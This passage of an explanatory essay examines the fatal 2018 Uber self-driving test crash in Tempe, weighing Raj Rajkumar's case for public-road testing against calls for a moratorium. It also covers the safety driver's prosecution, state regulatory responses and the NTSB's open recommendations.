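Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Meyer's *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death* (2019) reports that in March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 and that she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee, which he said made a crash not a matter of "if but when", and the prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

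## What did he think the crash meant for testing on public roads?

Days after Herzberg's death, Rajkumar still thought self-driving cars could not truly improve without testing on public roads. He did not say in any published remark how safe a car should be before a company tests it there, or who should decide. State officials and the NTSB considered those questions for the next two years.

### His argument

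Nearly all of it comes from his interview with Scientific American. It has four steps:

1. A death like Herzberg's was bound to happen at some point.
2. Simulation is useful but "can't be entirely faithful to the unpredictable situations" on real roads.
3. Road testing is therefore the only way for the technology to truly improve.
4. The technology could "save many lives over time" by reducing crashes.

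The magazine quoted him directly on simulation and on saving lives but paraphrased the rest, including his agreement that such an accident was "imminent". The magazine probably meant "inevitable", because he was agreeing with Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who had called a self-driving death "only a matter of time".

Nobody quoted him as saying that road testing should continue despite the death, though these steps lead naturally to that conclusion. He told the magazine that people in his field had "always dreaded" such a crash, and that "the transition time is the tough part". After the video came out, he told Daniels and Christie that everything about the crash "should be looked at in excruciating detail".

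He builds self-driving cars, so he had a professional stake in the matter. No comments he made about the crash after March 2018 have come to light, including any on the NTSB's two reports or on Uber's return to the roads in Pittsburgh, where he works.

### Does the argument work?

Christopher Hart had also predicted deaths. In 2016, while he was head of the NTSB, he said that "there will be fatal crashes, that's for sure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber is testing self-driving cars on city streets again*. Somebody will eventually die if enough companies drive enough miles, but that does not excuse this crash, which an attentive safety driver could probably have prevented.

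Rajkumar was right that simulation has limits, because engineers can only simulate what they have thought of. But Uber had thought of jaywalking, and its software still made no allowance for it. The NTSB found that Uber trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to teach them to look out for jaywalkers.

Simulation might not have caught the problem, which supports Rajkumar's case. A simulated pedestrian who was labeled clearly and consistently, as Herzberg never was, might have crossed the virtual road safely. Track testing is a better answer to his argument, because a real car with real sensors can approach a dummy pushing a bicycle, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to brake. His published remarks compare road testing only with simulation, not with track testing. Before Uber resumed road tests, it required its cars to pass more than 70 track scenarios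 without a safety-related failure.

A track cannot reproduce everything either, so some road testing is probably unavoidable. Medicines need human trials, but that does not make every drug ready for one. Likewise, the need for road testing does not mean that Uber's car was ready for Mill Avenue at night, at 45 mph, with one person on board.

In December 2018, the NTSB wrote to the US Department of Transportation that on-road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that someone needs to define what makes a system safe before road trials begin. This is compatible with Rajkumar's view, since he said that road testing improves the cars, not that it proves them safe. But he did not mention the need to define safety first.

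His claim about saving lives was a forecast, and the evidence since then from one company, Waymo, is encouraging. Roundtable's *Exclusive Interview with John Karmel* quotes figures from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent. Compared with human drivers in the cities where it operates, Waymo reported 84 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag, 73 percent fewer that caused injury and 48 percent fewer that police recorded. These are the company's own figures and appear to date from 2024. By August 2026 Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). That is still too few miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. About 37,000 people a year were dying on US roads in 2018, over roughly three trillion miles of driving. At that rate, average drivers would cause only two or three deaths in 200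 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are could have none by luck. Injury crashes are better evidence for now because they are far more common, but Waymo's record cannot show that Uber's car was fit to test in 2018.

The "transition time" has also turned out to be long. In a 2023 debate with Brad Templeton, the self-driving-car blogger, Rajkumar argued that such cars would not be mainstream within ten years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Impact Debate*. The format required opposing sides, so he may have put the case more strongly than he would elsewhere. If he was right, though, the rules for testing matter more, because the public will share the road with unfinished systems for longer.

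### The calls to stop or slow down

John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, told Daniels and Christie that Arizona had become "the wild West of automobile testing". His group wanted a national moratorium on testing all autonomous vehicles until investigators had found the cause of the crash. Other safety groups asked the Senate to pause a bill that would make such vehicles easier to deploy, warning that companies would be testing with "families as unwitting crash test dummies". But the bill's sponsor, Senator John Thune, said the crash showed why Congress needed to update the rules.

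The safety groups have identified a real weakness in Rajkumar's argument. Self-driving cars may save lives, but mostly in the future, while testing puts people at risk now who have not agreed to take part. Safety drivers at least accept the job, but a pedestrian has no way of knowing whether an approaching car is a test vehicle or how well it brakes.

A moratorium would also have had drawbacks. The NTSB took 20 months to determine the probable cause, and a pause that long would have stopped every company's testing because of one company's failures. If Rajkumar was right about how the technology improves, it would also have delayed any safety benefit. But some engineers thought going slower would produce better cars. KJZZ's *Should Autonomous Car Makers Slow Down Testing?* (2018) names Aviral Shrivastava, a computer scientist at Arizona State, as one of them.

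Rajkumar neither endorsed nor opposed a temporary moratorium in any published remark, but what he said does not rule one out. If road testing is the only way to improve the cars, a pause would only delay improvement, while a permanent ban would stop it. His call for an examination in "excruciating detail" also fits a pause, since there is little point in learning from a crash if testing carries on as before in the meantime.

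Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at South Carolina, criticised Uber more directly. He said its system was not ready for testing on public roads because "this was not a mature system", according to Stanford CIS's *Report on Uber crash questions testing of self-driving cars*. He said a car that does not know what is in front of it should "slow down rather than do nothing". The NTSB's findings on how Uber's software treated unidentified objects support his criticism. So does an internal Uber email, sent days before the crash, which warned of too-frequent crashes and serious problems with the system and its staff. The Information published the email that December.

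Rajkumar had called the technology too immature to operate without a human on board, whereas Smith said it was not ready for public roads even with one. Rajkumar's interview with Scientific American does not make clear whether he agreed. His later email about a "serious mismatch" comes closer to Smith's view, because it implies that Uber was testing in conditions its sensors were not suited to.

Alain Kornhauser, who chaired Princeton University's autonomous vehicle engineering programme, offered a more practical standard in May 2018. He thought companies should check that their cars stop automatically when necessary in the places where they are being tested (Krisher, 2018, *Feds*). Uber's car would have failed that check. His standard is compatible with everything Rajkumar said, because it restricts road testing without forbidding it.

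### Arizona suspends Uber and Pennsylvania lets it back

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had attracted self-driving companies by promising minimal regulation. Companies testing there needed no permit and did not have to report crashes to the state. California required a permit, $5 million of insurance, crash reports within ten days and an annual count of how often safety drivers took over.

On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, Ducey had issued an order that covered cars with nobody inside. Companies testing those cars had to send the state a written statement that they met a few basic requirements, although the state had no process for checking it. Uber had a safety driver in every car, so it did not have to send one. The order in effect treated a safety driver as enough protection, but the one in Tempe did not prevent the crash.

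Ducey at first warned against jumping to conclusions. On 26 March he suspended Uber's testing in Arizona and called the crash "an unquestionable failure", as Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reported. The suspension had little immediate effect because Uber had stopped testing everywhere a week earlier. In May Uber said it would not return to Arizona whatever the investigators found, and about 300 people there lost their jobs. The state did not change its testing rules in response. In November 2019 the NTSB pointed out that other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

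Pennsylvania had no testing guidance of its own when Uber tested in Pittsburgh before the crash. The state published its first guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had strongly influenced it. The guidance asks companies to test in simulation and on closed courses first, and to explain how they will deal with tired or inattentive safety drivers. Above 25 mph, a car needs either a second person in the front or one driver with enhanced training.

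Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving it. Smith told the Los Angeles Times he was glad that Uber had asked for permission, since the company had earlier suggested it might not.

Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018. Edelstein reported in *Uber Self-Driving Cars Are Back on Public Roads Since Fatal Crash* that it was running two cars, each with two safety drivers, on a one-mile loop. Uber limited them to 25 mph and, at first, to daylight on weekdays. Pittsburgh's mayor, William Peduto, had asked for the 25 mph limit in May so that a collision would be less likely to kill a pedestrian. His reasoning is consistent with the physics, since a car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. He had also said that Uber could not return until the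 federal investigation was over. Uber returned 11 months before the NTSB adopted its final report, though the city said it was satisfied by the time testing resumed.

These limits show that Uber could test on public roads at much lower risk than it had accepted in Tempe. Rajkumar's argument helps explain their drawback, which is that a car driving one mile of city streets in daylight meets few of the unpredictable situations that road testing is supposed to provide. The sensible approach is to add harder conditions gradually, as a car shows that it can handle easier ones.

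### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB wanted someone outside the company to check the company's plans before it tested on public roads. It made two recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, and two to Arizona. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated on 21 April 2026, lists all four as open.

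| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make companies submit a safety self-assessment if they test or plan to test on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments, including how companies monitor safety drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Make companies apply to test, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response |
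| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts review applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |

NHTSA already invited companies to submit self-assessments, but it did not require or evaluate them. By November 2019 it had received 16, while 62 companies held permits to test in California with a safety driver. An NTSB investigator, Ensar Becic, said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Jennifer Homendy, a member of the NTSB's board, accused NHTSA of putting technology ahead of saving lives.

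NHTSA (2020) rejected mandatory assessments in a letter to the NTSB that March. It wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to rate its response acceptable, but the NTSB currently rates it unacceptable.

NHTSA's objection is reasonable when applied to scoring the software, because there was no agreed test of how well a car recognises pedestrians, but it is a much weaker reason not to collect the assessments at all. A reviewer can also ask, without such a test, how many people will be in the car, who will watch the driver videos and whether the automatic brakes will be on. Pennsylvania's officials were already asking such questions.

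The NTSB closed a similar recommendation to the association of state motor vehicle officials in December 2020. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that in April 2024 the agency closed another, which had asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, after another company had bought Uber's self-driving unit. Arizona has since passed a law that requires companies to notify the state and certify certain facts, but BTW Media (2026) reports that it still relies heavily on the companies' own word. The NTSB's April 2026 page states that there are still no federal requirements for managing safety risks when companies test automated vehicles on public roads.
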